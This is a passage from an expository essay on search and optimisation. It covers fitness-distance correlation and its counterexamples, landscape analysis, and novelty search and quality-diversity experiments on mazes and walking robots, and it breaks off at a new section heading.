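Bossek and Sudholt (2023), in *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms*, analysed a version with one cell for each possible number of ones. They proved that it finds the optimum in expected time of order n² log n on any function whose score depends only on the number of ones, which includes all four functions here. For n = 20 there are 21 cells, and the algorithm picks its parent from the cell nearest the optimum at least once in 21 steps on average. A start with ten ones therefore takes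 at most about 21 × 155, or 3,300 steps. This is far fewer than 10^26 on the trap or 1.7 million on Needle, though the algorithm may be much slower than the (1+1) EA on OneMax.

But the result depends on a fortunate choice of cells. Sorting strings by their number of ones gives the search a direct route to the all-ones string, so the cells supply the direction that the objective lacks. Bossek and Sudholt acknowledge that swapping the meaning of zero and one at some positions would invalidate their proof. If the best string then had ten ones, for example, it would share a cell with 184,755 others, and the search would have to rely on the score to find it. They note that this can take exponential time if the scores within that middle cell are deceptive or flat. Wide cells can also make the search harder, since it may have to flip several bits at once to move from one cell to the next.

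*Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (Qian, Xue and Wang, 2024) offers evidence from problems with practical uses, such as choosing a limited number of sensor locations when each addition brings diminishing returns. For this type of problem, it compares MAP-Elites, which keeps a separate cell for each number of items chosen, with an evolutionary algorithm that has the same population size and mutation but makes all solutions compete together. MAP-Elites always reaches at least 63% of the best possible value in expected polynomial time. On at least one instance, the other algorithm needs exponential time to reach much more than half. Qian and colleagues attribute the difference to stepping stones, since a good small set can lead to a good larger one. The result shows that protecting solutions in separate cells can make a decisive difference, but not how often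 the simpler algorithm would be this slow on real instances.

None of these theorems is about novelty search, which ignores the score. Qian and colleagues found only preliminary theoretical work on it, including a hypothesis that novelty search eventually behaves like uniform sampling of the possible behaviours. If so, its chance of reaching a goal would depend on what share of those behaviours counts as success, and therefore on how the experimenter chose to describe behaviour.

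## Can we tell in advance that an objective will mislead?

Theorists worked out the running times for OneMax, Jump and the traps knowing the best string from the start. Someone with a new problem would like a warning before running the search, ideally a single number calculated from the objective. In 1995, Jones and Forrest proposed the best-known candidate, fitness-distance correlation, which measures how closely solutions' scores correlate with their distances from the goal.

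### Correlating score with distance

For each of N strings, let f be its score and d the number of bits that would have to change to turn it into the nearest best string. With f̄ and d̄ as the averages and σ_f and σ_d as the standard deviations, the correlation is

r = (1/N) Σ (f − f̄)(d − d̄) / (σ_f σ_d).

The correlation r runs from −1 to +1. When higher scores are better, a negative r means that scores tend to rise as strings get closer to the optimum, and a positive r means that they tend to fall. Jones set cut-offs by experiment. Galván-López, McDermott and colleagues report in *Defining Locality in Genetic Programming to Predict Performance* that Jones classed a problem as easy if r is −0.15 or lower, misleading if r is 0.15 or higher, and difficult in between. For the middle band, Jones also recommended plotting score against distance, because r can be near zero for different reasons.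 For instance, if scores rise toward the optimum in one half of the search space and fall toward it in the other, the two trends cancel in r but form an X in the plot.

A four-bit trap is small enough to work through in full.

| Number of ones | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strings | 1 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Distance from the optimum | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Score | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

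Over the 16 strings, the average score is 1.3125 and the average distance is 2. The covariance, the numerator of the formula, is 0.375. The standard deviations are 1.10 for score and 1 for distance, so r is about +0.34 and the trap counts as misleading. If just one of the 16 strings, the all-ones string, scored −1 and so continued the slope, r would be exactly +1. That string's influence shrinks quickly as strings get longer. The same kind of trap has an r of +0.59 at five bits and +0.98 at ten.

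On OneMax, r is −1 at any length because each step toward the optimum adds one point. On Needle, r is −√(n/(2^n − 1)). At four bits this is −0.52, which correctly classes Needle as easy, since there are only 16 strings to search. From nine bits upward, r falls inside the difficult band, and at 20 bits it is −0.004.

The value of r also fits the results on Goldberg's two-bit problem, which a genetic algorithm solved more often than he expected. With the scores used earlier (10 for 11, 8 for 00, 5 for 01 and 0 for 10), r is −0.19. Jones and Forrest found that r could also show when Gray coding would work better than ordinary binary. Gray coding writes whole numbers in bits so that consecutive numbers differ in just one bit.

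### What the correlation leaves out

Chicano and Alba's *Exact Computation of the Fitness-Distance Correlation for Pseudoboolean Functions* gives a formula that makes r much easier to interpret. Any score on bit strings is the sum of a constant, the separate effects of single bits, the effects of pairs, and so on up to all n bits together. When there is one best string, the covariance in r depends only on the single-bit effects, so interactions between bits affect r only through the overall spread of scores.

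In terms of schemata, the calculation takes the average score of strings with the right value at each position and subtracts the average score of strings with the wrong value. The covariance is minus a quarter of the sum of these differences. In the four-bit trap, strings starting with 1 average 1.125 and strings starting with 0 average 1.5, a difference of −0.375. The other three positions give the same difference, so the covariance is 0.375, as found above. The correlation r therefore summarises the order-one schema competitions, and it has the weakness Grefenstette found in static averages, that a running search doesn't sample strings evenly.

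It also means that r does not reflect a problem's size. Ten five-bit traps joined end to end have exactly the same r as a single one, +0.59, though one block has 32 possible strings and ten blocks have about 10^15. Scattering each block's bits along the string also leaves r unchanged, though it can affect whether crossover keeps good blocks together.

Chicano and Alba's own objection is that r can make an easy problem look difficult. Suppose that the first bit of a 100-bit string is worth 1,000 points and every other bit is worth 1. A search can set each bit correctly without regard to the others, yet r is only −0.11, which is in the difficult range. They proved that unequal weights can bring r as close to zero as desired if the string is long enough. Jones's plot would correct the mistake in this case, since it would show two separate bands of points, both sloping toward the optimum.

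### Counterexamples

*Fitness distance correlation and Ridge functions* (Quick, Rayward-Smith and Smith, 1998) describes functions that are highly misleading according to r but that both a genetic algorithm and a simple hill climber optimised easily. *On Classifications of Fitness Functions* (Jansen, 1999) gives the formula for one. Nearly every string scores its number of zeros, which leads the search toward all zeros. The exceptions are the n + 1 strings made of a run of ones followed by a run of zeros, such as 11100000. These form the ridge, and each scores n + 1 plus its number of ones.

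A hill climber first follows the slope to all zeros, where the ridge starts, unless it meets the ridge on the way. At each step along the ridge, exactly one single-bit change improves the score, and n such changes lead from all zeros to all ones. For n = 20, the (1+1) EA needs about 53 tries to make each change, so it should finish within about 1,200 tries on average.

Jansen calls the correlation for this function very small, but the formula gives +0.74 at 10 bits and +0.999 at 20. These values agree with the "highly misleading" verdict that Quick and colleagues describe. Comparing them with the running times of the earlier test functions shows how badly r can rank problems.

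| Function, n = 20 | r | Steps for the (1+1) EA |
|---|---|---|
| OneMax | −1.000 | about 160 |
| Jump, gap of 3 | −0.993 | about 19,000 |
| Jump, gap of 5 | −0.829 | about 7 million |
| Needle | −0.004 | about 1.7 million |
| Ridge | +0.999 | about 1,200 |
| Full trap | +1.000 | about 10^26 |

The ridge and the full trap have almost the same r, but their running times differ by a factor of about 10^23. The ridge contains only 21 of the 1,048,576 strings, so it has almost no effect on an average over all of them, but it is the only part of the space that the search needs. For Jump, r is misleading in the opposite direction. With a gap of five, Jump takes longer to solve than Needle, but r places it firmly among the easy problems because few strings lie in the valley. This failure applies only to a search that relies on mutation.

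Plotting the scores against distance from the optimum doesn't solve the problem either. Quick and colleagues found that a great many functions share a ridge function's plot, and that most of them are neither ridge functions nor easy to search. With ten-bit strings, there are about 3 × 10^16 ways to choose one high-scoring string at each distance from the optimum, and all of them produce the same plot and the same r. Only 3.6 million of those choices form an unbroken path of single-bit changes.

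Altenberg (1997), in *Fitness Distance Correlation Analysis*, gave a different kind of counterexample, with r near zero and no visible pattern in the plot. His function rewards strings that switch between 0 and 1 less often than expected for a string with that many ones. Flipping every bit leaves the number of switches unchanged, so strings near the optimum score no better on average than strings far from it. A genetic algorithm using only crossover still found the all-ones string in all 200 runs at 24 bits, 93% of runs at 32 bits and 41% at 50 bits. The successful runs at 50 bits examined only about a billionth of the search space, so the problem was fairly easy even at that length.

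With mutation alone, the search on the same function regularly reached the second-best strings, which are half zeros and half ones in two solid runs, but never got from there to the optimum. Crossover can do it in one step, since joining the first half of 11110000 to the second half of 00001111 gives 11111111. Mutation would have to pass through strings that score far worse.

Whether an objective misleads therefore depends on the search algorithm as well as the scores. Jones had worried about this himself and suggested measuring distance by the moves an algorithm makes. When Altenberg measured distance in switches, roughly the number of crossovers needed to reach the optimum, the correlation between score and distance became clearly negative and correctly predicted that crossover would succeed. He also tested evolvability, the share of offspring that score higher than their parents. It correctly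 predicted that mutation would reach high scores but miss the optimum, although calculating it took as much work as running the algorithm.

### The missing optimum

r is hard to use in practice because calculating it requires knowing the best solution, which is what the search is meant to find. It is still useful for research on solved problems, or for comparing two encodings on a small version of a task before attempting a larger one.

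Using the best solution found so far in place of the unknown optimum can reverse the answer on a deceptive objective. In the full trap, a search soon finds all zeros, with no sign of anything better. Each point of score lost then corresponds to one more bit of distance from all zeros, so r is −1 and the trap looks exactly like OneMax.

Other measures use only sampled scores, so they don't require knowing the optimum. Galván-López and colleagues mention one successor to r, the negative slope coefficient, which researchers developed to avoid that requirement. Three other approaches are common.

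**Autocorrelation** measures ruggedness. The experimenter takes a random walk through the search space, changing one bit at a time, and measures how well each score predicts the next. A low value suggests many local optima, where a hill climber can get stuck. But autocorrelation doesn't show whether the slope leads toward the optimum or away from it. At 20 bits, the autocorrelation between neighbouring strings is about 0.9 for both OneMax and the full trap. Jansen found a similar flaw in epistasis variance, which measures how much of the score a sum of single-bit effects fails to explain. It is the same for a function where two strings score 1 and the rest score 0 as for one where two strings score 0 and the rest score 1, even though nearly every string is optimal in the second.

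**A local optima network** is a map whose points are local optima and whose links show how a search can move between them. It can reveal a funnel, which is a cluster of local optima that draws the search toward one region. Malan and Engelbrecht (2013), in *A survey of techniques for characterising fitness landscapes*, explain that when a landscape has several funnels, a search that enters the wrong one can become trapped. The complete map for the 20-bit trap has two points. A hill climber that always takes the largest improvement reaches the global optimum, all ones, from only 21 of about a million starting strings, so a map drawn from sampled runs would almost certainly omit it.

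**Exploratory landscape analysis** combines many quick-to-compute measurements from one sample, such as how the scores are distributed and how well a linear model fits them. A statistical model trained on previously tested problems then uses these measurements to predict which algorithm is likely to do best on a new problem. This is a more modest aim than a universal difficulty score, and it resembles the approach Malan and Engelbrecht recommend. Its accuracy is limited by how closely the new problem resembles those already tested.

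No measure based on sampled scores can distinguish two functions that differ only outside the sample. A random sample of 1,000 strings from the 20-bit trap has a 99.9% chance of missing the optimum, all ones. If it does, every score in the sample would be the same on a second function, where all ones scores −1 and all zeros is the best string. Following the objective leads to the best string on the second function but away from it on the trap, so the sample can't show whether the objective will mislead.

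### Why no cheap test can always work

Reading the objective's formula, instead of sampling its scores, would avoid that limit. But He, Reeves, Witt and Yao proved in 2007, as Malan and Engelbrecht report, that no general measure of difficulty can make its predictions in polynomial time unless P = NP or BPP = NP. Polynomial time means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. BPP is the class it can solve in polynomial time using random choices, with a small chance of error. NP is the class for which it can check a proof of a "yes" answer in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that neither equality holds.

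An invented example shows why prediction is hard. Each string of n bits assigns true or false to the n variables of a logical formula. A string that makes the formula true scores n + 1, and any other string scores its number of zeros. If no string satisfies the formula, the score simply increases with the number of zeros, and the (1+1) EA quickly reaches the all-zeros string.

Suppose a fast test could always tell which objectives this algorithm solves quickly. If the test classed the new objective as hard, some string would have to satisfy the formula, because otherwise the objective would be easy. If the test classed it as easy, a short run of the algorithm would almost certainly find a satisfying string if there was one. The test would therefore provide a fast way to decide whether a formula can be satisfied, a problem with no known fast general solution.

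The theorem concerns measures that must work on every problem. It does not rule out a fast test that is reliable on a narrow class of problems, or usually right on the problems people actually face. But broad measures have a discouraging record. Malan and Engelbrecht observe that counterexamples usually appear soon after someone proposes a new measure, and that some researchers supply counterexamples to their own measures. They conclude that no single feature is necessary or sufficient for difficulty. Forrest and Mitchell had already found this for deception.

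### Applying the measures to neural networks

Müller (2011) extended fitness-distance plots and correlation to continuous problems, where a candidate is a list of real numbers, such as a network's weights. The correlation can mislead even with one weight, as in the two-valley loss from the beginning, L(w) = (w² − 1)² + 0.3w. For values of w spread evenly between −1.5 and 1.5, and with the sign of the loss reversed so that higher is better, r is about −0.6. A problem with that r counts as easy, but gradient descent with small steps ends in the poorer valley from 47% of those starting points. A single r for the whole range can't show which starting points will fail.

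In large networks, the distance to the nearest optimum is also hard to measure. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but not what the network computes. The units in a layer of 100 can be ordered in about 10^158 ways, so each good solution has at least that many equivalent copies, and two networks that behave identically can have very different weights. Even a researcher who already had a good network to compare against would need to find the closest of all these copies to measure the distance.

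Autocorrelation and exploratory landscape analysis do not require a known optimum, so they are easier to apply to a network's loss. It is harder to choose where to sample. Training starts from weights of a carefully chosen size and then follows one narrow route, and randomly drawn weights may reveal as little about that route as random strings do about the ridge. Sampling along the route would be more informative, but it requires training the network first. A short trial run could still warn of a plateau, but it would help less with a misleading slope, where the loss falls steadily at first, as it does when training is going well.

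## Does searching for novelty work better than pursuing the objective?

No easily computed measure reliably predicts whether an objective will mislead a search, so a method that doesn't follow the objective would be useful. Novelty search instead rewards candidates for behaving differently from those it has already found, and uses the objective only to recognise a solution. In the best-known experiment, by Lehman and Stanley, novelty search solved a maze in 39 of 40 runs, while the same evolutionary algorithm solved it in only three when it rewarded robots for getting close to the goal. Later experiments, including some of Lehman and Stanley's own, show how much this success depended on the maze's outer walls and on how the experimenters described a robot's behaviour.

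### How the algorithm scores novelty

Novelty search needs a behaviour characterisation, a list of numbers describing what a candidate did in a test. For a robot in a maze, the list could be the coordinates where it stopped. Two networks with very different weights then count as behaving identically if their robots stop at the same point. There are therefore far fewer distinct behaviours than possible networks, which is Lehman and Stanley's main reason for thinking the search need not take forever.

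The algorithm compares each new behaviour with those of the current population and with an archive of past behaviours that were unusual when they first appeared. Novelty is the average distance to the k nearest of these:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)],

where μ₁ is the nearest neighbour, μ₂ the second nearest, and so on. The experimenter chooses k by trial and error.

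Suppose k is 2. A robot that stops 2 and 3 units from its nearest neighbours has a novelty of 2.5. Another stops in an unexplored corridor, 20 and 30 units from its nearest neighbours, and has a novelty of 25. If the archive's threshold is 10, only the second robot's behaviour is added. Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, describe a version that raises the threshold when too many behaviours qualify and lowers it when too few do.

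The most novel candidates, instead of the fittest, produce the next generation, and the rest of the evolutionary algorithm stays the same. As their offspring fill the new corridor, candidates that stop there get lower novelty scores, so selection favors those that go elsewhere. The archive makes the search less likely to return to places it has already explored.

Some critics object that novelty is just another objective. Lehman and Stanley reply that an objective describes where a search should go, whereas novelty depends on where it has already been. The dispute is partly about words, but the difference matters in practice. A candidate at a local optimum of a fixed score keeps its advantage over its neighbours indefinitely, while a novel candidate loses its advantage as the search finds others that behave like it. Novelty search can still stall if no small change to any of its candidates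 produces a new behaviour.

### The maze experiments

Lehman and Stanley used NEAT to evolve neural networks that steered a simulated robot in two mazes. Six sensors measured the distance to the nearest obstacle in different directions, and four others indicated the general direction of the goal. The network had no map. A robot solved the maze if it was within five units of the goal when its time ran out. Both mazes had dead ends leading toward the goal, and in the harder one, robots had to pass through areas much further from the goal before they could reach it.

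The experiment compared three ways of choosing parents, with the same NEAT settings for each. Fitness-based search gave higher scores to robots that finished closer to the goal, measured in a straight line. Novelty search scored robots by how much their final positions differed from those of other robots. The third method, a control, gave every robot a random score. Each method had 40 runs on each maze, with up to 250,000 evaluations per run.

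| Selection by | Medium maze: runs solved | Mean evaluations | Hard maze: runs solved | Mean evaluations when solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 | 18,274 | 39 | 35,109 |
| Fitness | 40 | 56,334 | 3 | – |
| Random score | 21 | – | 4 | – |

The difference is much larger in evaluations than in success rates. On the hard maze, restarting after every failed run would take more than three million evaluations per solution with fitness-based search, compared with about 42,000 with novelty search. Selecting parents by fitness worked no better there than selecting them at random. Plots of where the robots stopped help to explain this. The stopping points cluster in dead ends in a typical fitness run, but spread fairly evenly through the maze in novelty search.

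NEAT already protects diversity by grouping networks into species, but the fitness runs still got stuck. The grouping depends on the networks' structure and weights, and very different networks can steer their robots into the same dead end. Novelty search instead rewards differences in what the robots do.

The result also held without NEAT. In 2009, Jean-Baptiste Mouret repeated the maze experiment with a different evolutionary algorithm that lacked NEAT's protection for genetic diversity. According to Lehman and Stanley, searching for novelty alone again found solutions fastest, while combining novelty with fitness found more exact ones.

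But straight-line distance is a poor objective for a maze. Someone with a map could measure distance along the corridors instead, which would remove most of the deception. Woolley and Stanley (2013), in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, acknowledge that an objective could reward specific intermediate solutions, but argue that the maze stands for problems where nobody knows the stepping stones beforehand. On that reading, the experiment shows that searching for novelty can work much better than pursuing a natural but misleading objective, though it does not show how often real problems have such an objective.

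### A walking robot

Lehman and Stanley's second experiment tested whether a simulated two-legged robot could learn to walk. In this task, falling as far as possible can score better than the first steps toward walking. The network controlling the robot had only two inputs, which were sensors that detected whether each foot was touching the ground. It controlled six joint movements at the hips and knees. Each test lasted 15 simulated seconds, or less if the robot fell.

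Fitness was the square of the distance the robot travelled. To measure novelty, the experimenters recorded the position of the robot's centre of mass once a second, relative to where it started, which gave 30 numbers over 15 seconds. A robot that stumbled in an unusual direction could therefore score as high on novelty as one that walked well.

Over 50 runs of each method, the best robots from novelty search travelled 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for fitness-based search. The best novelty robot travelled 13.7 metres, about twice the best fitness robot's 6.8. Only three fitness runs produced a robot that went further than four metres. More than 40% of the fitness runs settled on robots that took fewer than four steps, while 80% of the novelty runs found a repeating gait.

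Novelty search was also less consistent. The standard deviation of its distances was 2.57 metres, compared with 1.04 for fitness, so the outcome of a single run was less predictable. However, novelty search produced much smaller networks, averaging 88 connections compared with 273.

The comparison was not completely even. Novelty search used the robot's position at every second, while the fitness measure used only its starting and final positions. Lehman and Stanley argue that fitness could not have used the extra information without favouring a particular style of walking. They also left out the help that engineers usually give such robots, such as enforcing symmetry, building in a rhythm or making the task easier at first. The experiment is good evidence that novelty search can outperform a reward for distance alone, but it doesn't compare novelty search with a well-engineered objective.

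### Opening the outer walls

Both mazes were enclosed, so to stop somewhere new, a robot eventually had to learn to get around the inner walls. To find out how much this mattered, Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze. Robots could then wander out into unlimited empty space, where a slightly different heading led to a new stopping point.

Novelty search solved the open maze in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 39 of 40 when the maze was enclosed. Fitness-based search solved the open maze in 2 of 100 runs, not significantly different from novelty search. Lehman and Stanley rightly point out that pursuing the objective was still no better, but the result undermines the idea that novelty search needs no knowledge of the task. The outer walls had been limiting the search to useful behaviours without any effort from the experimenters.

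Many problems have no equivalent of walls or gravity to rule out useless behaviors. Lehman and Stanley give the example of pattern classification, where a network sorts inputs into categories. A network could sort 1,000 pictures into ten categories in 10^1000 ways, nearly all of them useless. Lehman and Stanley suggest that novelty search may need artificial constraints to be useful on such tasks.

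### What the behaviour characterisation gives away

A robot solves the maze by stopping in the right place, and the behaviour characterisation is the place where it stops. The designer has therefore specified which of the robot's many properties matter, though not where the goal is. If the characterisation were instead the direction the robot faces at the end, robots could produce every possible behaviour by turning around at the start.

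Lehman and Stanley tested several other descriptions on the enclosed hard maze. In one, they recorded the robot's position 200 times along its route, which gave 400 numbers instead of two. Novelty search still solved the maze consistently, with no significant loss of speed. They suggest that NEAT helps by starting with small networks, because complicated, erratic routes usually need larger networks and so appear later.

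In another test, they divided the maze into a grid and treated all robots that stopped in the same square as identical. They tried 24 grid sizes, from two by two upward, with 40 runs of each. Only the two coarsest grids clearly slowed the search. It was slowest with the four-by-four grid, taking 117,107 evaluations on average, about three times as many as with the original description.

A third test used fitness as the behaviour, so robots counted as similar if they finished at similar distances from the goal. This performed much worse than using final position, solving the maze in 11 of 40 runs. A robot in a dead end and a robot starting out on the necessary detour can be equally far from the goal in a straight line, so once the search has found the dead end, it no longer treats the detour as new.

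Eleven successes are still more than ordinary fitness selection achieved, which suggests that rewarding unusual scores can work better than rewarding high ones. But the evidence is weak. Lehman and Stanley report three successful fitness runs in one place and four in another. A two-sided test comparing the two methods gives a p-value of about 0.04 with three successes and 0.08 with four.

Kistemaker and Whiteson investigated which behaviours a search can safely treat as the same. Their main test used an artificial task where each candidate was four points on a 100-by-100 grid. All the points started in one corner, and mutations moved them by up to three squares in each direction. The search succeeded when the first point reached the opposite corner. The other three had no effect on success, so a good behaviour characterisation would leave them out. They ran each version 70 times, with up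 to two million evaluations per run.

| Behaviour characterisation | Result |
|---|---|
| First point only | 63,440 evaluations on average |
| First point and two irrelevant points | 21 of 70 runs failed |
| First point and three irrelevant points | 29 of 70 runs failed |
| First point, grid folded along the line from start to goal | 27,427 evaluations on average |
| First point, grid folded along the other diagonal | 64 of 70 runs failed |

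The two folds reduce the number of behaviours equally but have opposite effects. Folding along the line from start to goal pairs positions that are equally promising, so the search avoids exploring both. Folding along the other diagonal pairs the goal with the starting corner, so reaching the goal counts as the same behaviour as staying at the start.

Kistemaker and Whiteson conclude that two candidates should count as the same only if their descendants have similar chances of reaching each level of fitness, though they accept that this is impossible to calculate for a realistic problem. Their grid experiments help explain why Lehman and Stanley's coarse squares usually did little harm. Merging neighbouring positions hurt the search only when the merged squares were larger than a typical mutation, because the search then wandered at random inside a square until it happened to leave.

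Results from Kistemaker and Whiteson make the test with 400 numbers look less general. Again using NEAT, they compared describing a robot's behavior by its final position with describing it by eight positions recorded along its route. On the hard maze, the two descriptions worked about equally well. Kistemaker and Whiteson attribute this to a high correlation between the earlier positions and the last one, which meant the extra positions added little new information. On the medium maze, where the correlation was lower, the final position alone worked better.

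The result was reversed in a star-shaped maze with many narrow corridors. Recording eight positions was substantially better, even though the correlation was only slightly higher than in the medium maze. Kistemaker and Whiteson suspect that how robots got stuck in the same corridor mattered for their descendants. But they call the result puzzling, and it shows that even people who have studied the method closely can't reliably predict which description will work.

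So the objection that the designer supplies part of the answer is largely correct. To use novelty search, the designer must know which features of behaviour matter, but not how they should change on the way to the goal. This can make the task much easier when the right kind of behaviour is obvious but the route to it is not. However, Kistemaker and Whiteson warn that, in general, finding a good description of behaviour may be as hard as solving the original problem.

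### Covering the space evenly

Stephane Doncieux and colleagues argued in 2019 that novelty search tends to sample the space of behaviours uniformly, which would explain its success in the enclosed mazes. Random changes to networks produce an uneven spread of stopping points, because many poor controllers crash or go in circles. Selecting for novelty evens out the spread, and the goal area takes up a reasonable share of a small maze, so the search is likely to reach it. Opening the outer walls makes the surrounding space enormous while the goal stays the same size, so uniform sampling is less likely to find it.

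In Kistemaker and Whiteson's artificial task, the first point has 10,000 possible positions, so even sampling would find the goal in 10,000 evaluations on average. Novelty search needed about six times as many, partly because it had to spread out from one corner. Drawing candidates at random would have been faster, since every position is equally likely. Novelty search is worth using when random candidates cover the behaviours unevenly, as they do with the robots.

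Novelty search also tends to cover behaviours evenly only in the long run. Adding irrelevant points to the behaviour characterisation leaves the share of behaviours that count as success at one in 10,000, so a search that sampled evenly from the start would find the goal 200 times on average in two million evaluations. With two irrelevant points, 30% of the runs never found it, presumably because they were still spreading out through a space of 10^12 behaviours.

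If novelty search spreads across behaviours instead of heading for one, it should also have trouble with distant goals. Lehman and Stanley tested this on 360 randomly generated mazes, with shortest routes of up to 100 steps. Instead of neural networks, they used genetic programming, which evolves small computer programs. The programs could turn, move forward, and check whether a wall was directly ahead or the goal was roughly ahead. They ran each method ten times on each maze.

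Novelty search solved significantly more mazes than fitness-based or random selection, and it gained more from extra generations. This is stronger evidence than the two original mazes, since nobody had drawn these by hand to be deceptive. But all three methods did worse as the routes got longer, and none reliably solved more than a few mazes with routes longer than 80 steps.

Lehman and Stanley had predicted that straight-line distance would become less informative as the mazes got harder. The decline in the fitness runs is consistent with this prediction but doesn't establish it. Longer routes may also require more complicated programs, which are harder to find under any method of selection. The performance of novelty search declined too, even though it is never deceived by the distance to the goal.

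### Minimal criteria and mixtures

When the space is too large, a search can reward only some kinds of novelty. **Minimal criteria novelty search**, which Lehman and Stanley introduced in 2010, sets a candidate's novelty to zero if the candidate fails a basic requirement. In the open maze, for instance, the requirement could be to finish inside the original boundary. They compare this to natural evolution, where organisms can live in very different ways as long as they reproduce.

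Kistemaker and Whiteson report that minimal criteria can speed up the search by using knowledge of the task to shrink the behaviour space. The designer thus adds limits that the problem itself lacks. The criteria have to be modest, however, because if none of the early candidates can meet them, they all score zero and the search is on a plateau.

Another response is to **combine novelty with fitness**. Giuseppe Cuccu and Faustino Gomez worked on a task with a much larger space of solutions than earlier experiments had used, and found that selecting for novelty alone had no advantage over selecting for fitness. *NOVELEAT*, a student paper on a similar combination, gives the formula they proposed in 2011:

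score = (1 − p) × fitness + p × novelty.

Here p is the weight on novelty. Cuccu and Gomez got the best performance with p between 0.4 and 0.9, so it helped to give novelty substantial weight while keeping some weight on the objective.

Adding novelty and fitness scores can discard the diversity that novelty is supposed to protect. Meyerson and Miikkulainen (2017), in *Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones through Behavior Domination*, give an example with four candidates whose behaviour is a position on a line. The algorithm must delete one. It measures novelty using two nearest neighbours, rescales novelty and fitness from 0 to 1, and adds them with equal weight.

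| Candidate | Position | Fitness | Total with D at 21 | Total with D at 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| B | 10 | 11 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| C | 11 | 10 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| D | 21 or 22 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With D at 21, the algorithm deletes C, which is sensible because B is nearby and slightly better. If D moves out to 22, and so becomes more novel, the algorithm deletes A rather than C, although A is the only candidate at the other end. The remaining candidates then cover only 12 units of the line instead of 21. Meyerson and Miikkulainen call this effect "spooky action at a distance", and they show that two more elaborate ways of combining novelty and fitness have the same problem.

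Woolley and Stanley's more basic objection is that bringing back a deceptive objective also brings back its deception. They instead had a person steer the search by choosing promising behaviours on a screen. The computer then bred from these, ran a short novelty search from them, or optimised them for the objective. On the same deceptive mazes, this was three to four times as fast as novelty search alone, and eight to ten times as fast in clock time.

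This is good evidence that novelty search improves when something picks out its more promising discoveries. It is weaker evidence that objectives are unnecessary, because a person watching robots in a maze can see which have found the right detour, and a better objective would include that kind of knowledge.

### Keeping the best of each kind

Quality-diversity algorithms search for a collection of solutions that differ from one another and are each good for their kind. Solutions still compete on fitness, but only with others that behave similarly. According to *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume*, the two main examples are MAP-Elites and novelty search with local competition.

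MAP-Elites keeps the best solution found so far in each cell of the behaviour space. At every step, it picks an occupied cell at random, makes a mutated copy of the solution there, and tests the copy to see which cell it should compete for.

If the cells were small squares of floor in the hard maze, a robot at the start of the necessary detour would not compete with a robot in a dead end near the goal, so both would remain available as parents. But any success would come mostly from the division into cells rather than from the objective, because robots that stop in the same square are all about equally far from the goal. The choice of cells matters for the same reason that the behaviour characterisation matters in novelty search. The runtime proofs for MAP-Elites on bit strings also relied on cells that happened to lead toward the optimum.

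**Novelty search with local competition** scores each solution on its novelty and on how its fitness ranks among its nearest neighbours in behaviour, rather than within a fixed cell. It then favours solutions that no other solution beats on both scores. The neighbourhoods move as the population spreads, and a solution in a generally poor region can survive by being good for that region.

Both methods aim to fix a limitation that Lehman and Stanley acknowledge in novelty search, which doesn't reward improving a solution after finding it. A slow, clumsy robot that reaches the goal is as novel as a quick one if both stop in the same place. Lehman and Stanley suggest using novelty search to find approximate solutions and an objective to refine them.

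### Do diverse collections supply stepping stones?

Meyerson and Miikkulainen tested separately whether algorithms find, keep and use stepping stones. In their first test, the algorithms adjusted a single number that started between 0 and 1. The score had peaks near 10, 40, 70 and 130, with heights of 50, 150, 100 and 200. Mutations typically changed the number by about one. A search that follows the score climbs the first peak, but the next higher-scoring position is about 25 units away, across a valley.

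Novelty search found all four peaks fastest but did not reliably keep solutions near them. Once it has explored a peak, solutions there are no longer novel, so selection stops favoring them. Novelty search with local competition took longer to find the peaks but consistently kept solutions near the ones it found.

MAP-Elites keeps its solutions by design, but it explored slowly in this test. With many small cells, it rarely picks a parent from the edge of the explored region. For example, if 100 cells in a row were occupied, it would pick the outermost one once in 100 steps on average. Larger cells would make that choice more likely but also make it harder for a mutation to reach the next cell.

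Meyerson and Miikkulainen also tested their own algorithm, BDMA-2, in which a solution outranks another only if its advantage in fitness is at least as large as the distance between their behaviours multiplied by an adjustable weight. A solution therefore needs a larger fitness advantage to displace one whose behaviour is more different from its own. This avoids the problem in the four-candidate example, because moving D away from A can't cause A to lose its place. The algorithm selects half of its population this way and the other half for novelty alone. BDMA-2 found the four peaks almost as quickly as novelty search and was the best at keeping them.

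Two further tests measured whether the algorithms could use the solutions they had kept. In the first, the score formed a series of claws, each larger and more valuable than the last. Crossover between solutions at two of a claw's tips led to the next claw, but a third tip scored higher and led nowhere. An algorithm had to keep solutions at both useful tips and avoid settling on the third. The second test used a version of a standard test function whose score was random noise outside a narrow region. Each figure below is the average best score from ten runs of 10,000 steps.

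| Test | Fitness | Novelty | Local competition | BDMA-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claws, behaviour space least stretched | 2.55 | 6.49 | 6.02 | 22.41 |
| Claws, behaviour space most stretched | 2.55 | 9.36 | 6.13 | 9.57 |
| Noisy function, 10 dimensions | 2.71 | 2.85 | 2.82 | 3.02 |
| Noisy function, 30 dimensions | 2.71 | 2.68 | 2.71 | 2.79 |

The highest point on the first claw is 3, so a typical fitness run never got beyond it. Novelty search usually reached the second claw, which scores between 4 and 8. BDMA-2 went further in the first version, but its advantage over novelty search almost disappeared when the experimenters stretched one dimension of the behaviour space. A variant that adjusted its own weight during the search averaged 15.68 in the stretched version, so a poorly chosen weight caused at least part of the loss.

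The claws show that keeping low-scoring but distinct solutions can make later progress possible, which is the central claim about stepping stones. But Meyerson and Miikkulainen designed the claws to reward combining two preserved solutions, and they did not include MAP-Elites in the last two tests. On the noisy function, novelty search did slightly better than fitness-based search with 10 dimensions and slightly worse with 30, where solutions could differ in many more ways without getting closer to a good one.

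## What happens when something found without a target is made the target?

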